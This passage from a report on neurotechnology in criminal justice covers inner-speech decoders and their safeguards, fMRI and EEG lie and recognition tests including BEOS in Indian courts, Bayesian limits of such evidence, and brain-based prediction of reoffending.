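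The researchers found that inner speech looks much like a weaker version of attempted speech. Three participants silently said sentences that appeared on a screen, after up to an hour of training on inner speech and earlier training on attempted speech. With a vocabulary of 50 words, word error rates ranged from 14% to 33%. For the two participants who tried a 125,000-word vocabulary, the rates ranged from 26% to 54%. A decoder trained only on attempted speech did better than chance on inner speech, so a device could pick up private words it wasn't designed to detect.

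Participants produced all of that inner speech on request, but Kunz and colleagues then looked for words that nobody had asked for. One participant memorised three arrows and reproduced them with a joystick, a task in which many people silently repeat something like "up, right, up". The researchers could decode the directions from a speech area better than chance. They could not do so when the participant had to remember a single arrow or a drawing of connected lines, even though the hand movements were similar. When two other participants counted coloured shapes, the decoded numbers tended to rise as the count went on.

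These are probably the closest results in the literature to mind-reading. Nobody had told the participants to talk to themselves, and the electrodes still picked up part of their inner speech. But the researchers knew that the content was a direction or a number. In a freer test, they asked participants to think about things such as a favourite food or film quotation. The decoder produced more words than when participants tried to clear their minds, but the output was "largely gibberish". The researchers declined to publish the sentences because they couldn't tell whether the sentences matched what participants had been thinking.

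Kunz and colleagues also tested two safeguards. The first is a chosen keyword that the user must say silently before the system decodes anything else. In tests with one participant, the system correctly detected the keyword, or its absence, 98.75% of the time. The second safeguard trains a decoder to treat inner speech as silence. It worked on recordings, but the researchers had not yet tried it in live use. Both methods protect the user from accidental decoding, but neither would stop someone who controlled the device, such as an investigator who could run a decoder without these safeguards on the raw signals.

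### Fluent sentences from noise

An investigator with a poor recording might not notice that the decoded text is wrong. The Decoder reports that the language model in Brain2Qwerty's second version cut the share of wrong words from 55% to 39% but raised the share of wrong characters from 28% to 31%. When the brain signal was weak, the model tended to replace a garbled string with a fluent sentence unrelated to the original. For one participant, the system produced "had she not fallen down the stairs" when the target was "cars are not allowed on this road".

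Unlike a garbled string, the sentence about the stairs shows no obvious sign of error, and police investigating a woman's fatal fall could take it for a breakthrough. Anyone who presented decoded text in court would also need to show the output without the language model. Meta's researchers consider word and meaning errors more relevant than character errors, which makes sense for a patient who can correct a mistake, but a suspect who disputes the output will seem to be lying.

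Some decoding scores depend little on brain signals. Yang and colleagues describe a test of several programs that turn EEG recordings of people reading into text. The programs scored about as well when researchers replaced the recordings with noise. In some earlier evaluations, the software had also received the correct preceding words at every step, which makes the next word much easier to predict. Another audit tested MEG decoding with clips of varying length, and accuracy was 91% with real recordings and 66% with noise. With clips of equal length, accuracy fell to 5.1% with real recordings and 1.5% with noise. Both still beat the chance rate of 0.05%, but most of the original score had come from the length of the clips.

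Several employees of Uploading Inc, a company in the field, co-wrote the survey, and they have no obvious reason to play down the field's results. The survey also reports an attempt to replicate studies of inner speech that used EEG, the method police could use most easily. Across the datasets, on average only 36% of participants showed a statistically significant result, and accuracy was 2 to 39 percentage points below the original claims. Results can be better when the system chooses from a very short list. One study that combined EEG with a light-based measure of blood flow was 77% accurate at identifying which of four speech sounds people were imagining, against 25% by chance, but distinguishing four sounds would be little help in finding out where someone hid a knife.

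### A suspect who refuses

Suppose police arrest a man who will not cooperate, and a court lets them try a decoder on him. No EEG method reliably recovers free inner speech, even from volunteers. To use fMRI or MEG, they would have to take him to a specialist facility and keep his head still. Metal alone can spoil an MEG recording, as it did for one volunteer in the first Brain2Qwerty study. Implanting electrodes by force would mean brain surgery without consent or a medical purpose, and it is hard to imagine a court allowing that in a country where the ban Guterres proposes would make any difference.

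Even with the suspect in the scanner, the police would need training data from him. He could ignore the stories, close his eyes during the film or recite football results in his head. Jain notes that researchers can't verify whether participants in inner-speech experiments are following instructions. This adds noise to data from volunteers, but it would undermine any attempt to decode a hostile suspect's thoughts, because nobody could tell whether the decoder had failed or he had resisted.

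Even if the police overcame all this, they would have a record of what the suspect was thinking during the scan. An innocent man who has spent two days answering questions about a stabbing will think about it. He may rehearse the accusation to deny it, or imagine how the attack happened. Better decoding would recover these thoughts more accurately, but it couldn't establish whether he was remembering a scene or imagining it. Tests that look for recognition of a crime's details are designed to avoid this problem, and they need much less information from the brain than decoding does.

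So "mind-reading" is a poor description of what police could do to a suspect in 2026. No experiment described here recovered an intelligible stream of unprompted thought. The phrase fits a little better for people who already have speech implants, because the electrodes pick up some of their inner speech. They have also had the surgery and trained the decoder, so police who arrested one of them would not face the physical obstacle or much of the statistical one. Very few people have these implants, but those who do may depend on them to say anything at all, including to a lawyer.

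### Which barriers will last

Surgery will probably remain the strongest barrier, because better software won't make it acceptable to operate on an unwilling person. The scanner is also a physical barrier, but engineers are working on portable alternatives. The Decoder reports that Meta's team sees portable MEG sensors that work at room temperature as a route to clinical use, and that half the sensors performed nearly as well as the full set. According to UT Austin, Huth expects the Texas method to work with a portable device that measures blood flow with light, though at lower resolution.

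Decoders need training data from each person, but this statistical barrier is shrinking as models get more from the same recordings. *MEG-XL* (Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a decoder of heard words achieved a top-ten score of 57% with 13% of the usual training data, compared with 63% with all of it and 20% by chance. A 2026 competition also tests how well decoders adapt to new people as the organisers reduce the data available from each person. Success would help patients who tire easily, but it would also reduce the data police would need from a suspect.

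Accuracy also rises with more data, but this is of limited use to interrogators. Zhang and colleagues found that it improves log-linearly, so going from 10 hours of data to 100 would help about as much as going from one hour to 10. Jain recorded EEG from one person during about 49 hours of silent reading and found similar growth, with no sign of levelling off. Few suspects could be made to sit through that in a police station. A prisoner serving ten years would have the time, and might agree to it if a parole board offered something in return.

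Cooperation is harder to classify because it affects both the training data, which are poor if the person is inattentive, and the test itself, when the person can choose what to think about. If someone silently recited football scores during a police test, a better sensor would record the recital more clearly without revealing what the police wanted to know. But the resistance tests date from 2023 and used one kind of scanner, so they don't rule out a later method that could separate deliberate distraction from other thoughts.

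One of two reasonable readings is that coercive decoding is remote, and that legislators have more urgent problems, including cruder brain tests that police already use. The evidence on unwilling suspects supports this reading well. Kunz and colleagues had much better signals than any police force could get, but could not decode complete, intelligible sentences during free thought. They allowed that better recording technology might make it possible.

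The other reading is that law should come first, as Tang argued in 2023 when he called for regulation while the technology was still at an early stage. "We believe that nobody's brain should be decoded without their co-operation," he said in Physics World's *Decoder generates language from non-invasive brain scans*. *MEG-XL* likewise acknowledges "obvious privacy concerns" about inferring mental content from brain activity. The people reducing the barriers to decoding have good medical reasons to do so, so they won't stop when a decoder becomes useful to an interrogator, and probably nobody will notice exactly when that happens.

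The usual objection to early legislation, that it may block uses nobody has thought of yet, is weak against a ban limited to coercion. Such a ban wouldn't take a working tool away from police, and it wouldn't harm patients, because a speech decoder only helps someone who wants to speak.

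## Brain tests for lies and guilty knowledge

Police can get evidence from a brain recording without decoding anyone's thoughts by asking a narrow question and looking for one kind of response. Researchers and companies have built tests meant to show one of three things: that a person is lying, recognises a detail of a crime, or took part in it.

A court mainly wants to know whether a suspect committed the crime, and a test for lying or recognition can't establish that by itself. Suppose detectives show a man a photograph of the knife from a stabbing, and he denies ever having seen it. If he once owned the knife and sold it to the killer, he is lying and he recognises it, but he stabbed nobody. If he was very drunk that night, he may have stabbed the victim, not recognise the knife, and sincerely deny having seen it. BEOS, the EEG test that Indian police use, is supposed to detect participation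 directly. It would be the most useful of these tests if it worked, but it has the weakest evidence behind it.

### Scanning for lies

In a typical fMRI study of lying, volunteers answer some questions truthfully and others falsely, and researchers compare their brain activity in the two conditions. *Advanced neuroimaging and criminal interrogation in lie detection* sets out the theory that the truth comes to mind first, and that a liar has to make an effort to suppress it, which shows up in the scan as extra activity.

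Remembering something, choosing words and worrying about how an answer will sound also take mental effort, and an honest suspect in a murder inquiry is likely to do all three. A liar can do mental arithmetic during the control questions, which reduces the difference that the software is meant to detect. *Prospects of functional magnetic resonance imaging as lie detector* describes this trick and adds that a well-rehearsed story may take so little effort to tell that detection rates fall. The questioner's tone of voice could also affect the suspect's brain activity.

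*Integrating Brain Science and Law* reports that studies of fMRI lie detection often claim accuracy of 90% or more, but with willing and fairly relaxed volunteers. *Deceptively simple* cites a meta-analysis of nearly 24,500 judgments in which unaided people correctly distinguished lies from truth about 54% of the time. A method that remained 90% accurate in a police station would therefore be much more accurate than a detective's instinct.

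There are good reasons to doubt that it would. Volunteers in these studies usually lie because a researcher told them to, so they deceive nobody. Many of the findings are also averages over groups, whereas a court has to judge one person. A brain region can be more active during lies on average even though many individuals show no such difference. *Meta-analytic connectivity modelling of deception-related brain regions* cites an average test-retest reliability of 0.397 for fMRI tasks in general, which is low for a measurement that could send someone to prison. A score of 1 would mean that repeating the scan ranked people identically.

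Two American companies, Cephos and No Lie MRI, nevertheless sold fMRI lie detection, and a Cephos customer tried to use his results in court. The customer, Lorne Semrau, was a Tennessee psychologist whose companies provided psychiatric care in nursing homes. Federal prosecutors charged him with defrauding Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes, and he hired Cephos to show that he had billed in good faith. The first scan indicated that he was telling the truth about one set of accusations, but the second indicated that he was lying about another. Steven Laken, who ran Cephos, blamed the second result on fatigue and repeated that scan, which Semrau passed.

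In *United States v. Semrau*, a magistrate judge recommended excluding the scans in 2010, and a federal appeals court upheld their exclusion in 2012. American federal judges must check that expert evidence is reliable before a jury hears it. The method had some peer-reviewed research behind it, but nobody knew its error rate outside the laboratory, and scientists didn't generally accept it. Laken also conceded that he couldn't tell whether any particular answer was true, only whether Semrau had been truthful overall.

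Semrau had taken the scans without telling the prosecutors, which also counted against him because he could have hidden a bad result. The retest makes this problem worse. If a test wrongly passes 10% of liars and each attempt is independent, a liar who takes it three times has a 27% chance of passing at least once. A court that sees only the pass cannot account for the failures.

### The recognition test

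In a recognition test, the suspect sees or hears several possible details of the crime, only one of which is correct. Police Professional, a British trade magazine, gives the example of asking whether the killer stabbed, shot or strangled the victim. Someone who knows the answer should respond differently to it, while the options should seem much alike to anyone else. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know what lying looks like in the brain.

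Most researchers look for the **P300**, a rise in EEG voltage that begins roughly a third of a second after a person notices something both rare and meaningful. *Evidence of memory from brain data* (Murphy and Rissman, 2020) describes the standard procedure. The examiner mixes a few real details of the crime, called probes, with many irrelevant items of the same kind. The suspect also has to recognise a third set of items, called targets, and press a separate button for them. Targets should produce a P300 in everyone, so the examiner can use them to check that the recording works. If the response to the probes resembles the response to the targets, the examiner concludes that the suspect recognises the probes. Because EEG is noisy, examiners usually present several hundred items and average the results.

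This design protects innocent people well, provided they know nothing about the crime. If a question offers six equally plausible details, only one of them correct, a suspect who doesn't know the answer has a one in six chance of responding most strongly to the correct one. The chance of doing so on all four of four independent questions is (1/6)⁴, or one in 1,296.

The method has done well in laboratories since the early 1990s, when the American psychologists Lawrence Farwell and Emanuel Donchin tested it with a mock crime. According to *Combining Blink, Pupil, and Response Time Measures in a Concealed Knowledge Test*, participants memorised phrases such as "White Shirt", used them to act out the crime, and later denied recognising them. The test detected 90% of the people with guilty knowledge and produced no false alarms.

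The largest body of evidence comes from recognition tests that measure sweating instead of brain activity. *Current Research and Potential Applications of the Concealed Information Test* reports a meta-analysis of 80 laboratory studies with 5,198 participants. The effect sizes here are Cohen's d, the difference between the average scores of two groups divided by the spread of scores within them. The average was 1.55 across all the studies and 2.1 in those with a mock crime. A later meta-analysis by Ewout Meijer and colleagues found an average of 1.89 for the P300.

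These figures can be roughly converted into error rates. If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, and the examiner puts the cut-off halfway between the two averages, then

share of each group classified correctly = Φ(d/2)

where Φ(x) is the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An effect size of 1.55 gives 78%, 1.89 gives 83% and 2.1 gives 85%. To classify 90% of both groups correctly, a test would need an effect size of about 2.6. Many individual P300 studies do report more than 90%, as Murphy and Rissman note, but as an estimate for police work 90% is generous.

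### Beating the test

A guilty suspect can try to make the irrelevant items meaningful too, for example by wiggling a toe or silently saying his own name whenever certain ones appear. The irrelevant items then also produce a P300, and the probes no longer stand out. Peter Rosenfeld, whose laboratory at Northwestern University has published much of the research on P300 tests, and three colleagues tested this in 2004. In one experiment, the test detected 82% of guilty volunteers who didn't use these tricks but only 18% of those who did.

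Rosenfeld's group responded with a new version, the Complex Trial Protocol, in which the person acknowledges each item before doing the target task, so the two steps no longer compete for attention. Most people who use a mental trick during this version answer more slowly, which exposes them. They can avoid the delay by learning to perform the trick and press the button at the same time, but the P300 still detects more than 80% of them. Murphy and Rissman think countermeasures have only a modest effect on a well-designed test and may work only for highly trained people.

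### Real crimes and real memories

A bigger problem is that innocent people often know details of a crime. In one experiment that Murphy and Rissman review, some volunteers learned what the mock thieves were supposed to steal but didn't steal it. Their results were "essentially indistinguishable" from those of the thieves. A real suspect may have read about the crime, found the body or heard details from a detective during questioning. Rosenfeld advises keeping the details secret from everyone except the police, the culprit, eyewitnesses and victims. Police would have to guard them carefully from the first day of an investigation, and they can't always know what a suspect has heard.

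The opposite error occurs when the culprit doesn't remember the detail. Volunteers in a mock crime pay close attention to the object they have been told to steal, but someone drunk and enraged who grabs a weapon in a dark kitchen may never notice the colour of its handle. Details that only the culprit could know best protect innocent people, but they are often minor, so they may also be the ones the culprit is most likely to have forgotten.

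Researchers have tried to make their experiments more realistic. Students who "stole" an exam paper from a professor's mailbox were as easy to detect a month later as they were immediately afterwards, though researchers tested them only on the exam paper, the one thing they were sure to remember. In another study, people wore a camera for four hours of ordinary life, and researchers showed them words the next day. The P300 perfectly separated the 12 people who saw words related to what they had done from the 12 who saw only irrelevant words. This is encouraging evidence that the method can detect everyday memories, but 24 people are too few to measure a low error rate. With a true error rate of 10%, a study of that size would still produce no errors about 8% of the time.

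Better scanners may not solve the problem, because a sincere memory can be wrong. In a 2010 experiment that Rissman helped to run, people studied 200 faces and then, in an fMRI scanner, tried to pick them out from among 200 new ones. Software could tell correctly recognised faces from correctly rejected ones with 83% accuracy. But when people had the same feeling about two faces, the software had little ability to tell which one they had really seen before. It was mostly detecting the experience of recognition, so a witness who confidently identifies the wrong man could pass such a test.

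There is little evidence from real investigations, partly because researchers rarely know for certain who was guilty. Farwell and two colleagues reported no errors in 76 tests in a 2013 paper. Some of those tests concerned real crimes, but others looked for expert knowledge, such as what an FBI agent knows. Farwell has also long promoted the technique commercially as "brain fingerprinting". An independent team would need to repeat the work with real suspects before a court could rely on the reported accuracy.

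The newest studies use cheaper equipment and better software, but the lies they test are no more realistic. *Toward Robust EEG Classification Using Adaptive CNN–Transformer and Inception Architectures*, from July 2026, cites an earlier accuracy of 98.76% on a public set of EEG recordings of people lying. That figure applies only when the software has trained on other recordings of the same person. Police would therefore need recordings of a suspect telling known lies before they could test a new statement. *Psychobiological Correlates of Instructed Deceptive Responding*, an August 2026 study with a consumer headband, lists its neutral, low-stakes questions among its limitations and notes that muscle activity from speaking may have affected the recordings.

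### Brain fingerprinting in American courts

The most famous court case involving Farwell's technique was in Iowa, where Terry Harrington was serving a life sentence for murdering a security guard in 1977. In 2000 Farwell tested him and reported that his brain responded to details of his alibi but not to those of the crime. A district judge considered the evidence but refused to order a new trial. In *Harrington v. State* (2003), the Iowa Supreme Court ordered one because the prosecution had withheld police reports about another suspect.

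Supporters of brain fingerprinting often cite the case as a success, but the Iowa Supreme Court said it didn't need the test to decide the appeal and didn't consider it further. The result was also weaker evidence than it sounds, because Harrington had heard many details of the murder at his trial. Farwell had to test him on details he would not have learned there, and even a guilty man might have forgotten those after 23 years.

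Jimmy Ray Slaughter, a prisoner on death row in Oklahoma, also offered a Farwell test as evidence of his innocence. The state's Court of Criminal Appeals rejected his appeal, and Oklahoma executed him in 2005, according to Denis Cummings on the website Finding Dulcinea. Donchin told Cummings that he stood by the original paper but that it described preliminary work, and that researchers had never done the studies needed before using the technique in real life.

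### How BEOS differs

BEOS is meant to detect more than recognition. The Indian neuropsychologist C. R. Mukundan developed it in 2003, based on a distinction between knowing and remembering. You may know from the news that a bridge collapsed, but you remember it differently if you were standing on it. Psychologists widely accept this distinction. Mukundan also claims that remembering your own experience produces an electrical "signature" that mere knowledge does not, and that software can detect it in an individual.

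*Differentiating Perpetrator from Witness Using BEOS Profiling* (Yadav, Dahiya and Mukundan, 2013) describes the analysis. For each statement the person hears, the software compares the EEG from the three seconds before the statement with the EEG from the seven seconds after it begins. An increase in synchronised fast activity between certain pairs of electrodes supposedly indicates that the person is imagining movements or sights, and a combination of other changes counts as "experiential knowledge".

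This comparison is much less informative than the one in a recognition test. A P300 examiner can compare the response to "arsenic" with the responses to five other poisons, which an innocent person should find equally disturbing. BEOS compares the response to a statement with brain activity during the silence before it. A suspect who hears "I gave him the sweets mixed with arsenic" may react because she did it, because the accusation horrifies her, or because she can't help picturing the scene. She may also tense her scalp and jaw muscles, which produce electrical activity at the same fast frequencies.

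Yadav and colleagues tested the method on 20 pairs of people. One member of each pair played a number game, searched for objects, broke a flowerpot and collected coins from it, while the other watched. Another 13 people neither acted nor watched. When the researchers tested the pairs 15 days later, those who had acted showed more signs of imagined movement than those who had watched. The other 13 showed fewer signs of experience than either group.

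These are differences between group averages. The published summary does not report how many individuals the test would have misclassified, which a court needs to know. The experiment also left out the most important kind of innocent person, someone who was absent but has repeatedly heard a detailed accusation and imagined carrying it out. Mukundan, who invented the test, helped run the study.

Stanford law professor Hank Greely told the medical broadcaster ReachMD that no peer-reviewed publication had described BEOS and that he had only a pamphlet from its creator. The 2013 study, which came some years later, is a conference summary of at most two pages, and an outsider could not reproduce the analysis from it. Folha de S.Paulo reported in October 2026 that the international scientific community had still not validated BEOS.

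### The review that India dissolved

In May 2007, the Indian government's Directorate of Forensic Science appointed an outside committee, led by the director of the National Institute of Mental Health and Neuro-Sciences, to examine BEOS and suggest improvements. Folha de S.Paulo reports that the committee found the technology below the ideal standard. But a 2009 article from The Times, reproduced in Stanford Law School's *Can A Machine Read Your Mind?*, reports that the committee said BEOS should be ignored.

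The directorate dissolved the committee on 13 May 2008, so it never delivered a final report. *Brain Mapping* (2010), a minister's written answer in the Lok Sabha, India's lower house, gives the reasons. The committee had spent almost a year on a three-month task, the full committee hadn't visited the Mumbai and Gujarat laboratories, and it had offered no concrete guidelines for further evaluation. The directorate had also objected to its interim report on scientific grounds.

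Some of these complaints may have been fair. But the Mumbai and Gujarat laboratories, which were running the tests under review, had representatives at the meeting that unanimously agreed to dissolve the committee. The minister also cited "encouraging findings" from the Gujarat laboratory's own study of brain mapping. If the committee was too slow, the obvious remedy was to appoint another, but the minister's answer mentions no replacement.

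State laboratories in Gujarat, Maharashtra and Karnataka continued testing, examining 443 people between 2008 and early 2011, according to Lok Sabha's *Committee on Brain Mapping* (2011). The annual total fell from 227 in 2008 to 78 in 2010. India's Supreme Court banned compulsory tests in 2010, but the decline had begun earlier. Karnataka's laboratory stopped testing in early 2009 because it had no expert. By December 2022, the state's police had a new device and a senior officer was urging all investigators to use it, according to The South First's *Karnataka Police is encouraging Brain Fingerprinting tech for crime detection* (2022).

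### Aditi Sharma's conviction

On 12 June 2008, thirty days after the committee was dissolved, a court in Pune convicted Aditi Sharma of murder. Prosecutors said that Sharma, a 24-year-old business student, had left her fiancé, Udit Bharati, for another man and later returned to poison Bharati with arsenic. She agreed to take the BEOS test. Murphy and Rissman write that she listened in silence to statements including "I got arsenic from the shop" and "I had an affair with Udit", and that the software reported experiential knowledge.

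The statement about the affair was true whether or not she had killed him. The other statements followed the investigators' version of events, so the test couldn't reveal a version the investigators hadn't thought of. It could only add apparent scientific support to their theory.

The judge called the BEOS results "just one of the links in the chain of circumstantial evidence", according to *Brain Signature Profiling in India* (Puranik, Joseph and colleagues, 2009). The prosecution also had a polygraph result and called 32 witnesses besides the BEOS expert. Sharma and her husband, Pravin Khandelwal, received life sentences.

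The Bombay High Court later released Sharma and Khandelwal on bail. Murphy (2009), in *Update on Indian BEOS case*, reports that the court found no real evidence tying Khandelwal to a conspiracy and thought someone might have planted the poisoned food that police linked to Sharma. Neither order mentions BEOS. Bail isn't an acquittal, but the omission is revealing, because a test that could really detect Sharma's memory of poisoning Bharati would be the best available answer to the suggestion that someone had framed her.

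### What a positive result is worth

Suppose ten of a company's 1,000 employees took part in a theft, and police give all 1,000 a recognition test that flags 90% of guilty people (its sensitivity) and clears 90% of innocent people (its specificity). The test would flag 9 of the 10 thieves and 99 of the 990 innocent employees. Only 9 of the 108 people flagged, or about 8%, would be guilty.

The test is much more informative about someone whom police already have good reason to suspect. Bayes's rule is easiest to apply here in terms of odds:

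odds of guilt after a positive result = odds before × sensitivity / (1 − specificity)

With the figures above, a positive result multiplies the odds of guilt by 0.9/0.1, or 9. If the other evidence makes a suspect 80% likely to be guilty, the odds are 4 to 1 before the test and 36 to 1 after a positive result, a probability of 97%. A negative result divides the odds by 9.

| Probability of guilt before the test | After a positive result | After a negative result |
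|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 50% | 1% |
| 50% | 90% | 10% |
| 80% | 97% | 31% |

A test with 90% accuracy can sometimes be useful in court, but failing it doesn't automatically make someone 90% likely to be guilty, because that likelihood also depends on the other evidence. If police test everyone with access to a building, most of the people they flag will be innocent. If they test one person against whom they already have strong evidence, a positive result will usually be right, though mainly because of the other evidence.

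But the 90% specificity may not apply to a strong suspect, who has probably spent hours hearing about the crime. Suppose 80% of innocent people who know the details test positive. A positive result then multiplies the odds of guilt by only 0.9/0.8, or 1.125, and raises the probability of guilt from 80% to 82%. A judge who relied on the laboratory figure would put that probability at 97%. Nobody can do this calculation for BEOS, because nobody has published credible figures for its sensitivity and specificity in suspects.

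### Leads and exonerations

Defenders of these tests say critics hold them to the wrong standard. Puranik and colleagues, who worked at the Mumbai state laboratory, reviewed judgments in ten groups of cases and found none in which a court had convicted someone on BEOS alone. Judges used it to corroborate other evidence and acquitted some suspects with positive results when the rest of the case was weak. In a case involving the murder of a schoolteacher, police used the tests only to guide the investigation and never submitted the results to the court.

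The argument about corroboration doesn't work, because a positive result is only worth admitting if it can tip a doubtful case towards conviction, and then the court needs to know how often innocent people test positive. Puranik and colleagues also conclude that a suspect with a negative result would still be convicted if the other evidence was sufficient. In practice, then, the test can help the prosecution but may do little for the defence.

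Court verdicts can't validate BEOS either. Puranik and colleagues describe a series of murders of women and children in which a servant tested positive and his employer negative. A trial court convicted both men, and a higher court later acquitted the employer, which seemed to support the test. But in 2025 India's Supreme Court acquitted the servant in the last of his cases. Because an acquittal doesn't prove innocence, this doesn't show that the test was wrong, but the case can no longer count as a success for BEOS.

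The case for using brain tests to generate investigative leads is better, because police can check a lead. If a test points to a hiding place and officers find the stolen goods there, the discovery is good evidence even if the test was worthless. The South First reports that Karnataka police credited brain mapping (BEOS) with helping to solve an 18-month-old theft of gold from an elderly couple. However, the couple already suspected the domestic worker who was tested, and she also took a polygraph, so the case is weak evidence that BEOS found anything detectives would have missed.

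A false lead can do lasting harm even if it never reaches a courtroom. Detectives who believe they have found the culprit may stop looking for anyone else. A positive result can also influence later evidence. In two of the cases that Puranik and colleagues describe, the suspect confessed either to the BEOS expert or after the test, and the laboratory counted the confession as support for the result. If the result helped to produce the confession, the confession is not independent support for it.

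**Clearing innocent people** is the most attractive use. Andrew (2025), in *Neurotechnologies in the Justice System*, suggests that brain-based tests might reduce wrongful convictions based on false confessions or perjury. A good recognition test could sometimes do this. If a man has confessed to a murder but shows no response to details the killer must have noticed, police have reason to doubt the confession.

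Guilty people can pass the test because they never noticed details of the crime or no longer remember them. In the example above, a negative result reduced the probability of guilt from 80% to 31%. If the test detects only 60% of guilty people, a negative result reduces it only to 64%, which may justify further investigation but wouldn't exonerate anyone.

A case in Kerala shows the risk of treating a negative result as proof of innocence. The Times reported in 2009 that two priests and a nun, accused of murdering another nun, had obtained bail after BEOS tests showed "no memory of the killing". In 2020 a trial court convicted the nun and one of the priests. The Kerala High Court suspended their sentences in 2022 while they appealed. If the convictions are right, the tests were wrong about both of them, and if not, two innocent people were convicted despite correct results.

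India could learn much about BEOS from the hundreds of tests its laboratories have run. Independent scientists could select old cases in which DNA or other strong evidence has since identified the culprit, and give the original recordings to analysts who don't know the outcome. They would have to include cases in which the test didn't help the investigation, or the successes would look more impressive than they are. Guterres's call for independent review and public reporting would support such a study, but the Indian government said in Lok Sabha's *Brain Mapping Units* (2010) that no national agency monitored the laboratories.

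## Brain-based prediction of crime and brain stimulation of offenders

Judges and parole boards already estimate who will offend again, and many use a risk score. Neuroprediction adds brain measurements to that estimate. Some researchers also hope to lower a person's risk of reoffending by stimulating the brain. Guterres's proposed ban covers both uses if they are compulsory or coercive.

Brain scans are expensive, so using them to predict reoffending is worthwhile only if they improve on ordinary risk scores, which combine facts such as age, criminal record and drug use. *The Neuroprediction of Recidivism*, Allen's 2021 doctoral dissertation, reports that the most common scoring tools are 63% to 74% accurate at best, while clinical interviews predict rearrest little better than chance. Age alone is very informative and costs nothing to look up. In one US government study, 67.6% of offenders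 released at 21 or younger were rearrested within eight years, compared with 13.4% of those released at 65 or older.

### The 2013 rearrest study

*Neuroprediction of future rearrest* (Aharoni, Vincent and colleagues, 2013) describes the best-known attempt to predict crime from brain scans. The researchers used fMRI to scan 96 men in two New Mexico prisons before their release. The men watched letters flash on a screen and had to press a button for X, which appeared 84% of the time, but not for K. Because X was so common, pressing became a habit, and on average the men wrongly pressed for a quarter of the Ks.

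During these mistakes, the researchers measured activity in the anterior cingulate cortex, a region deep between the two halves of the brain that helps people notice errors and adjust. They chose the exact spot in advance, using scans of 102 people who were not offenders, so they couldn't pick whichever spot in the prisoners' brains happened to fit the arrest records.

The researchers then followed the men for up to four years. Not counting minor parole violations, police rearrested 60% of the men with lower activity and 46% of those with higher activity. After the researchers adjusted for age, psychopathy scores, addiction and mistakes on the task, the men with lower activity had about twice the odds of rearrest.

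A gap of 14 percentage points between two groups is little help in predicting whether any one man will be rearrested. If a parole board had predicted rearrest for every man in the low-activity half and no rearrest for the others, it would have been right in roughly 57% of cases. If it had predicted rearrest for all 96 men, without any scans, it would have been right in 53%.

Aharoni and colleagues wrote that their results do not show whether anyone should make predictions about individuals, and they doubted that brain measures alone could ever outperform existing tools. They thought courts could better justify using such measures to decide who gets treatment than to decide sentences.

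### Testing the forecast on other people

A model fitted to 96 men will partly fit their peculiarities, so it should be tested on men whose data weren't used to fit it. Poldrack (2013), in *How well can we predict future criminal acts from fMRI data?*, did this with the data Aharoni's team had released. He and a colleague fitted the model to nine-tenths of the men, tested it on the other tenth, and rotated the groups until every man had been tested. They repeated the whole procedure 100 times.

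They scored the forecasts with a standard measure of error:

Brier score = average of (p − y)²

Here p is the forecast probability of rearrest, and y is 1 if police rearrested the man and 0 if they didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always forecasts 50% scores 0.25. Over the four years, a model that gave every man the same forecast scored 0.214. Adding brain activity improved the score to 0.207, and adding age as well brought it to 0.203. Poldrack called the gain from the scan "exceedingly small". When Aharoni's team later reported "modest to strong" accuracy, Poldrack replied that in their new paper they still hadn't tested the predictions the way he had.

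Several later papers examined the same men. Steele, Claus and colleagues (2015), in *Multimodal imaging measures predict rearrest*, added EEG recordings for 45 of them. Young adults reoffend more than older ones, but brains mature at different rates, so Kiehl, Anderson and colleagues (2018), in *Age of gray matters*, tested the idea that the apparent age of a man's brain might predict rearrest better than his actual age.

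Kiehl and colleagues first used structural scans of 1,332 male offenders to find 38 brain measures that change with age. They then studied rearrest among 93 of Aharoni's 96 men. Depending on the type of measure, brain age explained 12.5% or 17% of the variation in rearrest, compared with 3.2% for actual age. This improvement looks larger than it would in a new group, because the researchers chose seven of the 38 measures that helped to separate the rearrested men from the others, and then tested those seven on the same 93 men.

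Allen, whom Aharoni supervised, ran a much better test of the original idea in 290 other men and 248 women. He found "modest support" for it. Cingulate activity helped to predict felony rearrests in women and violent felony rearrests in men. This only partly replicates the 2013 study, which found its strongest effect for nonviolent crime and had too few violent rearrests to analyse separately.

*Neuroscience informed risk assessment and management in forensic mental healthcare* (Haveman, Jin and van Dongen, 2026) gives the most favourable recent summary. In one study it cites, accuracy rose from 68–75% to 72–80% when researchers added biological measures to facts such as previous convictions and cannabis use. If that held up in ordinary practice, a parole board would judge four or five more prisoners in every hundred correctly. This would be worthwhile, but small samples tend to exaggerate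 such gains, and Haveman and colleagues say more research is needed first.

### From a group to one prisoner

A parole board could rely on a brain scan only if the same person would get roughly the same result a month later. Duke Today (2020) reported a reanalysis by Ahmad Hariri and colleagues, who had themselves done much of the research on predicting individuals' thoughts and feelings from fMRI tasks. They concluded that such measurements were highly suspect for individuals, although fMRI was still good at showing which brain regions a group of people uses for a task.

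The outcome measure is also imperfect, because the researchers counted arrests, not crimes. A man who returns to a heavily policed neighbourhood is more likely to be caught than one who commits the same offences elsewhere. Parole boards worry most about violence, but police rearrested only nine of the 96 men for it. When an outcome is that rare, most of the people a test flags will be flagged wrongly, as in the example of the thieves among a company's employees.

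Defenders of neuroprediction can fairly point out that every risk score draws conclusions about individuals from data about groups. A parole board does this when it holds a 22-year-old longer because young men reoffend more, and he can't change his age. Aharoni and colleagues add that brain activity, unlike the age at which someone first offended, can change. A prisoner with a poor result might therefore get therapy instead of more time in prison.

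The group problem isn't a special objection to brain scans, but it does mean that scans must add enough to the existing tools to justify their use. Haveman and colleagues warn that scans can also create self-fulfilling prophecies, in which people who learn of a brain abnormality start to behave as they think it makes them behave. On present evidence, the small and uncertain gain from a scan doesn't justify using it to lengthen anyone's detention.

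### Weak currents and aggression

Aharoni and colleagues suggested that treatments that change cingulate activity might reduce reoffending. Most stimulation researchers have instead targeted the prefrontal cortex behind the forehead, which helps people control impulses and is easier to reach from the scalp.

They mostly use **transcranial direct current stimulation (tDCS)**, which passes a weak current between pads on the scalp. Much of the current flows through the scalp, but some enters the brain. It is too weak to make neurons fire by itself, but it tends to make those under the positive pad slightly more responsive to their usual inputs. Researchers compare tDCS with a sham treatment, in which the device switches off soon after the tingling starts, so that people can't easily tell which they are getting.

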